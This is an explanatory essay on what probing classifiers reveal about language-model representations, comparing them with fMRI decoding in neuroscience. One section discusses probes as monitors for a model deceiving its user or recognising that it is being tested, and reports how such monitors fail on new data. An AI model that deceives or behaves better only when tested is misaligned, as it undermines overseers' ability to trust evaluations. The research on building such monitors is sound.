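# What a failed or successful probe tells us about a model's internal concepts

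## What is a probe, and what can its result be evidence for?

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property of a text from the internal activity of a neural network, usually a language model. The network itself doesn't change during this training. The property can be as simple as a word's part of speech or as complex as whether the model is deceiving its user. When a probe predicts well, people tend to conclude that the model "represents" the property, and when it predicts badly, that the model lacks it. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) found both conclusions in the literature, along with words such as "quality" and "usability" that authors often left undefined.

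Belinkov traces probing to 2015, when researchers predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network. Alain and Bengio introduced the name "probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) and observed that categories became easier to separate with each deeper layer.

### Activations and the residual stream

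A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into an embedding. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, at every token position. In Meta's Llama-3-8B, each activation holds 4,096 numbers. The model has 32 layers, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 activations in addition to its ten embeddings.

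Each layer adds to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream:

activation after layer n = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer n

Each layer reads from this sum, computes something, and adds the result back. That result stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Layers also contain attention heads, which copy information from one token position to another, so the activation at the last token can carry information about the whole text.

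The embedding of the last token depends only on that token, not on the rest of the text. In *What are They Thinking*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes on last-token activations to detect whether a short passage involved ambition, investigation, democracy or envy. On Llama-3-8B, accuracy was close to 50 per cent at the embedding stage and well above that at every later layer.

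### A linear probe, worked by hand

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and compares it with a threshold:

score = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here h is the activation, w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant that places the threshold at zero. A positive score means "yes".

Suppose a model's activations consist of only two numbers, and we train a probe to tell French texts from English ones. Training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them step by step so that French examples score higher and English ones lower. In this example, it ends with weights w = (1, −1) and bias b = −1.

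| Set | Language | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | French | (2, 0) | 1 |
| Training | French | (6, 3) | 2 |
| Training | English | (4, 4) | −1 |
| Training | English | (0, 2) | −3 |
| Held out | French | (5, 1) | 3 |
| Held out | French | (3, 3) | −1 |
| Held out | English | (1, 2) | −2 |
| Held out | English | (5, 3) | 1 |

Neither number alone separates the training texts, but the difference between them does. A probe with different weights also gets all four training examples right. Its weights, w = (2, −1.5), are the average French activation minus the average English one, and b = −3. In full-scale models too, according to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), many probes can reach equal accuracy along different directions, and accuracy cannot show which of those directions, if any, the model uses.

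The probe is tested on held-out texts because a probe with 4,096 weights can usually separate a few thousand training examples whatever their labels. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained on 70 per cent of their examples, kept 10 per cent for validation and tested on the remaining 20 per cent. In the toy case, a threshold at zero classifies only two of the four held-out texts correctly.

Unlike accuracy, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on where the threshold is set. It is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The held-out texts form four French–English pairs: 3 against −2, 3 against 1, −1 against −2, and −1 against 1. The French text scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Perfect ranking gives 1, scores unrelated to the label give 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means that the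 ranking is reversed. The chance level for accuracy depends on how common each label is. If nine texts in ten are English, a probe that has learned nothing and always answers "English" is 90 per cent accurate.

AUROC depends only on how a score ranks texts, so it can miss other things the score measures. For example, one score might be 1 for French texts and 0 for English texts, while a second adds half a point to the first whenever the text is about food. Both rank every French text above every English one, so both have an AUROC of 1, even though the second partly measures food. Klein (2026) uses a construction of this kind in *Decodability Is Not Validity* to argue that predicting a label well does not establish what a score measures.

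### Concepts as directions

A weighted sum is a very limited way to read activations, and researchers who rely on it usually assume the linear representation hypothesis, which is that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. A direction here is a fixed list of numbers that the model adds to the activation in proportion to how strongly the concept applies. For example, *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains that if language has a direction, subtracting each English sentence's activation from that of its French translation should give roughly parallel differences across many sentence pairs.

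Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write the idea out as a sum:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Suppose an activation is the sum z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …, where each z is the strength of one concept in the text and each a is that concept's direction. A probe with weights w then returns z₁(w·a₁) + z₂(w·a₂) + …, which measures the first concept cleanly only if w·a₁ is 1 and the product of w with every other direction is close to 0. For example, if French text adds (1, 0) to the activation and formal text adds (1, 1), the weights (1, −1) give 1 for French and 0 for formality. This probe measures French perfectly, even though its weights don't point in the direction that French text adds.

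Garg and colleagues also prove that linear probes cannot always read concepts that are stored as directions. If at most k of m concepts are present at a time, a non-linear procedure can recover all of them from activations with on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions. Linear probes need a number of dimensions that grows almost as fast as the square of k. A model could therefore store a concept as a direction that no linear probe can read because other concepts interfere with it.

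Researchers have not settled how well real models fit the hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as models that place the days of the week on a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, because any feature that isn't a direction can be treated as an exception. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch connect reading a concept with a linear probe to changing it by pushing the model's representation along a direction. But Lee and colleagues note that the formal results cover only a model's last layer, while linear probes tend to do best in the middle layers.

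When a model represents the days of the week as points in order around a circle, a linear probe on the circle's two coordinates can pick out "Saturday or Sunday", because a straight line can separate those two neighbouring points from the other five. It cannot pick out "Monday, Wednesday or Friday", because no straight line separates those three from the rest. The model holds the same information about the day in both cases, so the probe's result depends on how the researcher grouped the days.

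### Four claims that one result can seem to support

"The model has the concept of French" can mean at least four things.

| Claim | Meaning | What having the concept would amount to |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable by some probe | Some procedure, however complicated, recovers the language from the activation | The activation carries information about whether the text is French |
| Linearly decodable | A weighted sum and a threshold recover it | French texts lie on one side of a flat boundary, where a later layer could easily pick them out |
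| Computed | The model's own weights produce one quantity that follows the language | The model sorts texts into French and not French |
| Used | Changing that quantity changes later computation as a change of language would | The model treats the text as French, and can do so wrongly |

A good held-out score from a linear probe is evidence that the property can be decoded linearly from the model's activations, at least for the kind of text in the test. It does not by itself establish that the model computed the property as a variable or uses it. Neuroscientists call the inference from "decodable" to "represented" the decoder's dictum, and they dispute it for brains as well.

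Activations can contain information that a nonlinear probe can decode but a linear probe can't. Suppose French texts have the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and English texts have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Multiplying the two numbers gives the language every time. A linear probe instead adds a bias b to a weighted sum of the two numbers, and classifies the text as French if the score is positive and English if it is negative. For any weights, the two French scores add up to 2b, and so do the two English scores, but classifying all four texts correctly would require the French sum to be positive and the English sum to be negative. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the eye as a natural example. The signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but the brain has to process them further before a linear decoder could identify the object.

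A linear probe can decode a property that the model itself never computes. In real models, language is easy to decode linearly. *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching* (2025) reports that a classifier told pairs of languages apart with an accuracy of 0.96 to 1.00, using a single number derived from each final-layer activation. This result doesn't establish whether the model computes which language a text is in. Suppose a model separately tracks whether a text contains "the", whether it contains "le", and whether it has accented letters, but never combines these clues. A probe could still identify French well by taking a weighted sum of them.

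There is evidence that probes pick up properties a model had no reason to compute. Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers trained models on data where a linguistic property never varied, so it could not help with the task, yet probes could still learn to predict it. Sam Marks's post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024) reports that linear probes could also read XORs of unrelated properties, which seemed of no use to the model. An XOR of two properties is true when exactly one of them holds. The discussion of this result was inconclusive. One commenter suggested that the model computes each property slightly differently when the other is present, which would let a probe read the XOR even if the model had no separate variable for it. Another thought that models might compute many combinations early on in case they are useful in later layers. A third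 tried the experiment on a different model and got above 90 per cent on the single properties but at most 75 per cent on the XOR, which a probe can reach by detecting only whether at least one property holds.

A model can compute a property of its input without using it, and whether it uses the property depends on the task. When a model adds up the numbers in a French invoice, it may well compute that the text is French, and the result may stay in the residual stream through every later layer, but the total does not depend on it. If the model has to reply in the language of the invoice, the same result could matter a great deal.

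To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the activation and observe the output, which is called an intervention. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) identified the axis along which English and Chinese sentences differed most in Qwen 3.5-2B, a small model from Alibaba, and pushed activations along it while the model answered English prompts. At layer 18, the share of Chinese characters in the output rose to 99.4%, compared with 2.7% for an equally large push in a random direction. The push had less effect in early layers, so the result applies only to certain layers. The push was also five times the average gap between the two languages on that axis. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can set the output language, but not that the model ordinarily relies on it.

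Scholars disagree about which of the four claims should use the word "representation". Baker and colleagues accept that different projects need different notions, and point out that on the most permissive one, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Harding's notion in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* is stricter. It requires that the activations carry the information, that the system use this information for its task, and that the activations be able to misrepresent. For example, if a model mistakes a Catalan sentence for French and answers in French, the error makes it natural to say that the model has a concept and misapplied it.

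### What a monitor needs

Developers would like to use probes as monitors that detect when a model is deceiving someone or has recognised that it is being tested. Activations are attractive for this because a classifier that reads only the model's words has to infer its "thoughts" from them. Abdelwahab and colleagues note that the words are a poor guide when the model is trying to mislead.

If some weighted sum of a model's activations reliably rose whenever the model deceived, it would be a useful alarm even if no later layer used it. But a probe can be accurate on held-out data from the same source as its training data and still fail on data from elsewhere. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports a probe for malicious requests, trained on activations of Google's Gemma-3-4b-it, that was 98.8 per cent accurate on held-out data from the same source but classified only 7.5 per cent correctly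 on HarmBench, a different collection of harmful requests. A deception probe that had learned the wording of its training examples would fail in the same way, and testing it on held-out data from the same source would not reveal the problem.

Evaluation awareness means that a model distinguishes a test from real use. The weaker claims about it are easy to support, because test prompts and real requests often differ in wording and format. A probe can separate them by those differences, much as the imaginary French probe added up accents and articles. The claim that the model has inferred it is being tested is stronger, because it is about a computed variable. A developer deciding how far to trust good behaviour in a test needs evidence for a claim about use, namely that the model behaves better because it has inferred it is being tested.

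## Why does decoding information from a brain not show that the brain represents it?

Neuroscientists trained classifiers on brain activity for more than a decade before researchers did the same with language models. Much of that work used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks, called voxels, and returns one number for each. A voxel 3 mm across in the visual cortex contains something like 40,000 neurons, as de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) note in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*

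### Multivariate pattern analysis

Researchers call the decoding of such scans multivariate pattern analysis, or MVPA. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) explain it in *Decoding the Brain* with an imaginary experiment in which people look at gratings (patterns of parallel stripes) tilted at two different angles.

1. The researchers scan each person's brain during many presentations of each grating.
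2. They choose a region to analyse, here the primary visual cortex (V1), where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex.
3. They treat each presentation as a list of numbers, one per voxel, and train a linear classifier to tell the two tilts apart. They repeat this with a different part of the data held out for testing each time, and average the results.

This is a linear probe applied to voxels instead of activations. If its average accuracy is reliably above chance, the scans contain information about the tilt.

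Before MVPA, researchers usually averaged the activity of a whole region. If one tilt raises activity in half of the voxels and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, the average stays the same, but a classifier can still find the pattern. In 2001, Haxby and colleagues used these patterns to show that activity in the temporal lobe distinguished faces from other objects even when they left out the "fusiform face area", which others had taken to be a specialised module for faces.

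A good decoding score supports different conclusions depending on the test data. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, consider a classifier that tells one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog. It should work even on signals from the retina, because any two different images produce different signals there. To find out whether a brain region separates cats from dogs in general, the researcher has to test the classifier on animals not in the training set.

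### The decoder's dictum

If the classifier passes that test, many neuroscientists would say that the region represents the difference between cats and dogs. They would be relying on the decoder's dictum. As Ritchie and colleagues state it, if a researcher can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They count a state as a representation only if it plays a role in the system because of the information it carries, so their dictum treats successful decoding as strong evidence that the brain uses the information.

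They found the dictum stated or implied in both experiments and reviews, but rarely defended, so they reconstructed the argument for it:

1. When MVPA succeeds, the neural activity contains information about the experimental condition.
2. If a population of neurons encodes something, it must be possible to decode it from their activity.
3. A neural state represents what it carries information about, provided the information is in a format that the brain can use.
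4. Linear classifiers are similar enough to the brain's own decoding to stand in for it.
5. Therefore, when a linear classifier decodes some information, this is good evidence that the brain represents it.

Ritchie and colleagues reject the fourth premise because a linear classifier will use any weighted sum of voxels that separates the conditions, whether or not any neuron computes that sum. They call such classifiers "informationally greedy". The premise looks plausible because a neuron, like a linear classifier, does something like adding up weighted inputs. Neuroscientists also regard linear classifiers as a cautious alternative to non-linear ones, which they distrust because they are powerful enough to extract almost anything from a scan.

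de-Wit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking who receives the signal. They imagine a thermostat connected to a heater by a wire. In one design the heater runs for as long as current flows. In another, each pulse of current switches the heater from on to off or from off to on. The same pulse therefore means different things in the two designs, and an engineer who measured only the wire could not tell which. An MVPA study measures the wire and supplies a receiver of its own, the classifier. The receivers that matter for V1 are the areas to which it sends signals, such as its neighbour V2.

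Kriegeskorte and Douglas are more favourable to linear decoding. They argue that if a linear classifier succeeds, a single neuron with inputs from enough of the pattern could read out the same information, though they accept that this reveals little about what the brain computes. Ritchie and colleagues deny that decoding shows even that the brain can use the information. They have a good case for fMRI, because no neuron receives a voxel's blood-oxygen level as input, so a weighted sum of voxels may not correspond to any sum that a neuron could compute.

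### Orientation in V1

V1 is a good place to test the dictum because neuroscientists know a lot about how it encodes orientation. Neurons that prefer the same orientation sit together in columns, which in humans are about 0.7 to 0.8 mm wide. A standard voxel is about 2 mm across and covers several columns with different preferences, so it should respond about equally to every orientation. Yet in 2005 Kamitani and Tong decoded the orientation of gratings from 3 mm voxels.

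They suggested that voxels sample the columns unevenly. By chance, one voxel contains slightly more neurons that prefer a left tilt and another contains slightly more that prefer a right tilt, and the classifier adds up many of these small biases. If so, MVPA can detect structure finer than a voxel.

Other researchers proposed that the classifier uses a much coarser pattern. Voxels in V1 tend to respond more strongly to stripes that point towards the centre of gaze. *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1* gives the example of a grating that tilts to the left. Its stripes point roughly towards the centre in the upper left and lower right of the visual field, so the parts of V1 that correspond to those two quarters respond more strongly. A right tilt produces stronger responses in the parts that correspond to the other two quarters. A classifier could tell the tilts apart by comparing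 the responses to different quarters of the visual field, without any information from individual columns.

A third proposal traces this coarse pattern to the edge of the image. Experimenters usually show gratings inside a ring-shaped aperture. Roth, Heeger and Merriam (2018) explain in *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex* how the aperture can produce an apparent preference for orientation. Where the contrast of the stripes changes, as it does at the aperture's edge, the image contains additional orientations and stripe widths. These depend on the angle between the stripes and the edge, so the total response near the edge changes with the stripes' tilt. The researchers simulated voxels that summed the responses of neurons tuned to all orientations equally, so the voxels should have had no preference. They still responded most to stripes that pointed towards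 the centre.

The simulation also predicted that a different aperture would rotate the preferred orientation by 90 degrees. Roth and colleagues tested this on thirteen people, who saw gratings at 16 orientations through either a set of rings or a set of wedges. Their classifier was highly accurate when trained and tested on the same shape, but fell below chance when trained on one shape and tested on the other. After they shifted the orientation labels of one set by 90 degrees, it worked across shapes almost as well as it had within one. A classifier that relied on the orientation of the stripes would not have needed the shift. In an earlier experiment, members of the same group had moved the scanner's slices by half a voxel. This should have disrupted any information from individual columns, but decoding was just as good.

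The dispute continued because showing that the aperture matters does not rule out other sources of information. Alink, Krugliak and colleagues (2013) had already argued, in *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps*, that classifiers don't depend on a coarse pattern across the whole of V1. Roth, Kay and Merriam (2022), in *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1*, analysed scans of eight people who had each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. They fitted two models to every voxel. One gave all orientations equal weight, so any apparent preference could come only from effects such as the aperture's, while the other could weight each orientation separately. On average the two predicted new responses about equally well, and each explained only about 3 per cent of the variance. But the model with separate weights predicted better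 in the voxels with the clearest signals, and the preferences it found remained after the researchers removed everything the simpler model explained.

These preferences changed smoothly across V1 and mostly pointed towards the centre of gaze, whereas uneven sampling of columns would have scattered them at random. V1 voxels therefore carry some real information about orientation at a coarse scale, but the classifiers in many earlier experiments could have succeeded because of the aperture alone. The researchers were right that V1 represents orientation, but they already had good reasons to believe it from recordings of single neurons, and the decoding added little to those reasons.

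Some conclusions from the same experiments don't depend on where the information came from. Roth and colleagues mention that a classifier can decode from V1 activity which of two orientations a person is attending to. The picture is the same in both cases, so attention must have changed the activity in V1, whichever signal the classifier used.

### Motion in V1 and V5/MT+

Ritchie and colleagues use visual motion to argue that the dictum fails even when it is applied only to the region where decoding works best. Neuroscientists regard the area V5/MT+ as specialised for motion, and most of its neurons respond to the direction of motion. In V1, fewer than half of the neurons are sensitive to motion, and they are not grouped into columns by direction. Yet Seymour and colleagues reported in 2009 that a classifier identified motion with 86 per cent accuracy from V1 and only 65 per cent from V5/MT+.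 They declined to draw strong conclusions from the comparison because the two areas might be organised differently.

The aperture is a likely reason for the high score in V1. *Brain representations of motion and position in the double-drift illusion* describes later work which found that voxels in V1, V2 and V3 respond more to motion away from the aperture's edge, while the bias in V5/MT+ is towards the centre of gaze and doesn't depend on the edge. Dots drifting right move away from the edge on the left side of the aperture, and dots drifting left move away from it on the right side, so the classifier can again succeed by comparing large parts of the visual field.

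The low score in V5/MT+ may also come from the measurement. *Decoding the direction of imagined visual motion* cites a proposal that neighbouring columns in this area prefer opposite directions. A voxel that covers both columns would add their responses and lose most of the difference. The accuracy ranking of the two areas could then reflect stimulus shape and voxel size more than which area the brain relies on to see motion. For the same reason, a failure to decode something is weak evidence that a region lacks it. In monkeys, fMRI classifiers failed to decode the identity of faces in an area where single neurons clearly encode it.

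### Tying decoding to behaviour

If a person uses the information in a brain region to do a task, that information should differ between the trials they get right and the trials they get wrong. Williams and colleagues tested this in 2007 with a task in which people had to tell shapes apart. They decoded the shape's category from the early visual areas and from the lateral occipital cortex, a later stage of the visual system. In the lateral occipital cortex, the classifier succeeded only on trials that the person got right. In the early areas, it succeeded whether the person was right or wrong, so people could answer wrongly even when their early visual cortex carried information about the correct category.

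This is better evidence than accuracy alone, and it suggests that the answers depended on the lateral occipital cortex, but a lapse of attention could both weaken the pattern there and cause the mistake. Ritchie and colleagues add that even V1 activity can predict behaviour, and in one experiment it predicted whether people were seeing a visual illusion. They don't conclude that V1 represents the illusion, since V1 encodes simple features such as brightness and orientation. Activity in V1 affects later areas, which determine the response. A region can therefore contain information that predicts behaviour, but in a format that the brain has to transform before using it.

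They propose measuring distances between patterns of activity, instead of only testing whether a classifier can separate them. Psychologists have long represented people's judgements as a space in which stimuli that seem similar lie close together. A researcher can build a second space from brain activity, where two stimuli are close if they produce similar patterns, and compare the two. Sha and colleagues did this with pictures of animals and objects. The brain areas that best matched people's judgements seemed to arrange the pictures along a gradual scale from less to more animate, with no sharp division between living and non-living things. A classifier that sorted the pictures into "animate" and "inanimate" would have succeeded whether the brain areas used a gradual scale or a sharp division.

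Distances can also predict how quickly people respond. Signal detection theory, a standard model of perceptual decisions, treats a person as comparing evidence with a threshold, much as a linear classifier does. Decisions are easier and faster when the evidence is further from the threshold. If a classifier gives one picture a score of 3 and another a score of 0.2, a person should categorise the first one faster. Ritchie and Carlson, with others, found this relationship in an fMRI study and in a study using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that neurons produce. Ritchie and colleagues argue that such results make it implausible that the information is in an unusable format, because the format itself predicts the behaviour. They do not claim that the results prove representation.

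That caution is justified, because a blurred picture might both weaken the patterns in many areas and slow people down. Distances in an area that plays no part in the decision could then still predict response times. Predictions about particular errors are harder to explain this way. Chetverikov and Jehee (2023), in *Motion direction is represented as a bimodal probability distribution*, decoded from each scan how probable every direction of motion was. The result often had two peaks, which predicted the size and direction of people's errors. A general loss of clarity would explain larger errors, but not their direction. To establish that behaviour depends on an area, neuroscientists still have to change its activity, for example by temporarily inactivating it.

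### Decoder weights and activation patterns

Researchers also want to know where the decoded information is. It is tempting to look for the voxels with the largest weights, but a classifier can give a large weight to a voxel that contains no information about the condition at all. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show this with two measurement channels, which could be two voxels or two electrodes:

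x1 = signal + noise

x2 = noise

The noise might be the person's heartbeat, which reaches both channels. The table gives four measurements in which the signal is 1 or −1 and the noise is three times as large.

| Signal | Noise | x1 | x2 | x1 − x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| −1 | −3 | −4 | −3 | −1 |

The sign of x1 matches the sign of the signal in only two of the four rows. Subtracting x2 from x1 removes the noise and recovers the signal exactly, so the ideal decoder has the weights (1, −1), which are equally strong even though x2 carries no signal. A surgeon who used these weights to locate a brain function might cut in the wrong place.

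A linear classifier can even give more weight to a channel that does not differ between the conditions than to one that does. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the two conditions differ only in x1, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier gives x2 twice the weight of x1. Its output correlates with the condition at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for x1 alone and 0.04 for x2 alone.

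The decoder's weights describe how to extract the signal from the channels. To find out how strongly each channel reflects the signal, one needs what Haufe and colleagues call the activation pattern. For a single decoder, it is

a = Σx w / var(ŝ)

where w is the list of weights, ŝ is the decoder's output, var(ŝ) is the variance of that output, and Σx is the covariance matrix of the channels. This matrix has each channel's variance on the diagonal and the covariance between channels elsewhere. In the table, x1 has a variance of 10, x2 has a variance of 9, and their covariance is also 9. Multiplying by the weights (1, −1) gives 10 − 9 = 1 for x1 and 9 − 9 = 0 for x2. The decoder's output has a variance of 1, so the activation pattern is (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in x1 only.

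With several decoders at once, the weights form a matrix W with one column for each decoder, and the formula becomes

A = Σx W Σŝ⁻¹

where Σŝ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the decoders' outputs. Neuroscientists still use this transformation. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to MEG data for exactly this reason, that raw weights may fall on places whose only contribution is to cancel noise.

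The formula shows where the decoder's output is reflected in the data, whatever that output measures, so it cannot correct a decoder that has learned the wrong thing. If an orientation classifier actually tracks the edge of the aperture, its activation pattern maps the response to that edge.

### From brains to artificial networks

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, apply these lessons to machine learning. The choice of probe matters in both fields. A powerful decoder can identify objects even from signals in the retina. Similarly, if each layer of a network depends only on the one before, a later layer cannot add information about the input, so a powerful enough probe could decode the same information from any earlier layer. An unrestricted probe therefore cannot show at which layer the network computes something.

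Limiting the probe to weighted sums makes the layers comparable, but the limit needs a justification. Neuroscientists often argue that a linear probe imitates the next stage of processing. Ivanova and colleagues reply that most steps between layers are non-linear, as are many computations inside real neurons. A later layer might therefore use information that a linear probe misses.

They also recommend running the analysis in the opposite direction, with an encoder that predicts the activations from the properties of the input. This measures how much of the activity a property explains. For example, the sounds of words and the grammar of sentences might be equally easy to decode from a network. If the sounds explain far more of the variation in its activations, the network is closer to a sound processor than to a grammatical parser. A decoder would not reveal this, because it uses only the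 variation that helps it predict the label.

The measurements are much better in artificial networks. A researcher can record every number in every activation without noise, and rerunning the same input gives the same result, apart from tiny rounding differences. Nothing corresponds to a voxel that blends thousands of neurons, so the explanation for the low motion score in V5/MT+ has no direct counterpart. The fourth premise of the dictum is also more plausible here. A later layer receives the activations themselves and begins by taking weighted sums of them, so it could compute the same sum as a linear probe, though it may not.

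Interventions on a model are also easy to run. A researcher can remove or alter one direction in one layer and leave the rest of the activation unchanged, which is usually far more precise than anything neuroscientists can do to a brain. But Ivanova and colleagues point out that removing information about parts of speech from an early layer would harm a network even if it doesn't process parts of speech until several layers later. The experiment would show that the network needs the information, but not where it uses it.

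Recording activations without noise does not make a probe's weights easier to interpret. For Haufe and colleagues, "noise" includes any activity other than the signal of interest, and an activation contains a lot of information about other things. The French probe in the previous section had weights of (1, −1) because it had to cancel formality, just as the decoder here cancels a heartbeat. Better recording doesn't remove the problem with the aperture either, because the aperture was in the pictures, not the scanner. Similarly, if the true statements in a training set are mostly about geography and the false ones mostly about medicine, a probe can separate them by topic even when the activations are recorded perfectly.

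## How can an accurate probe measure something other than the concept it is named for?

A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones may detect their topic instead, since the activations contain that too. It will still be accurate if topic predicts truth in the dataset. A powerful enough probe can also learn from the training labels how to compute the answer itself from something simple in the activations, such as which word the model has just read.

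### Control tasks

Many English words are almost always the same part of speech, so a probe that labels parts of speech could succeed by identifying each word and memorising its label. How well it can do this depends on its expressivity, the range of functions it can compute. A linear probe can compute only weighted sums of the numbers in an activation, while a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, can combine them in many more ways.

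Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can memorise. They give every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it keeps wherever it appears. "Dog" might be an adverb in every sentence, and "ran" a plural noun. The language model cannot have learned these labels, because the researchers made them up, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. It can still do well on new sentences, since most of their words also occur in the training data. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

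selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives results from probing ELMo, a language model from 2018, for 45 parts of speech. In the last row, random weights replace the trained layers.

| Probe | Activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
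| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

On ELMo's layer 1, the MLP beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points on part-of-speech tagging but by more than 21 on random labels. The MLP's accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. The linear probe also memorises a good deal, getting 71 per cent of the random labels right. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word depends grammatically, the MLP does slightly better with random rules (93.0) than with real grammar (92.3).

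Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Probes on layer 1 are slightly more accurate, but word identity is easier to read from that layer, and the probes may be using it. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this explains the difference, in which case layer 2 might represent parts of speech at least as well.

The MLP probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, when the correct label was singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe found signs of "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combined them into a category that the model itself had not applied.

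### Untrained networks

Another way to find out how much the probe contributes is to train it on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing about language, but its activations still depend on the words it receives. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) did this with an LSTM, a type of network common before today's language models. Probes trained on the full training set were only 3 percentage points less accurate on the untrained network than on the best trained one for parts of speech, and 8 points less accurate for a much finer set of grammatical labels.

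When trained on 1 per cent of the data, the probe on the untrained network did worse than a rule that gives each word its most frequent label. Zhang and Bowman proposed that, with plenty of data, the probe had memorised combinations of neighbouring words. They then trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from an activation, and these probes worked better on the untrained network than on any trained one.

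*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this baseline into a statistical test. The title refers to a demonstration from 2009, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and a standard analysis found activity that predicted social emotions. The test compares a trained network with many random copies of it:

p = (1 + number of random copies that match or beat the trained network) / (1 + number of random copies)

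With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. The researchers applied the test to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Linear probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer, but none did significantly better on BERT than on its random copies. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only at the middle layers.

The other layers may still encode parts of speech, since much of that information is already in the word embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. The test measures what the trained layers add, so a probe can fail it even when the property is easy to decode.

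*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained four kinds of probe to separate true from false statements about animals, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B. All four had an AUROC of 1.0 on the trained model and between 0.50 and 0.58 after the researchers randomised its weights. The probes clearly depended on something the model had learned, but it could be something other than truth. Models learn many properties in training that may correlate with truth in a particular dataset.

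### The dispute over simple probes

The usual argument for linear probes is that they compute little themselves, so if a weighted sum of activations recovers a property, the model has already done most of the computation. A more expressive probe can do more of that computation itself, so its success is weaker evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

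Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite policy. If probing is meant to find out how much information the activations R contain about a label T, they say, the natural measure is mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average prediction error, measured in bits, is never below it. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the best probe gives the closest bound. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the probe "found" the structure or "learned the task", and researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train.

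The entropy of English part-of-speech tags, H(T), is 3.61 bits. A deep probe on BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so the activations carry at least 3.38 bits of information about part of speech. The same kind of probe left 0.39 bits when given only fastText embeddings, which are the same for a word in every sentence. By this estimate, BERT's use of context added only 0.16 bits. In six of the eleven languages tested, BERT did no better than fastText.

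Pimentel and colleagues prove that if no two sentences produce the same activations in BERT, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, because one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from them. Researchers would then learn something about English from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easy information is to extract, and they acknowledge that many people who prefer simple probes already had this in mind.

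The objection defeats the argument that simple probes measure information more accurately, but simple probes are useful here for a different reason. Mutual information concerns whether some probe could decode a property, which is true of almost anything the text determines. A linear probe tests the narrower claim that the information is in a form a linear function can decode. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a compromise, counting the bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who has the activations. A probe that is complicated or needs many examples requires more bits, even if it ends up just as accurate.

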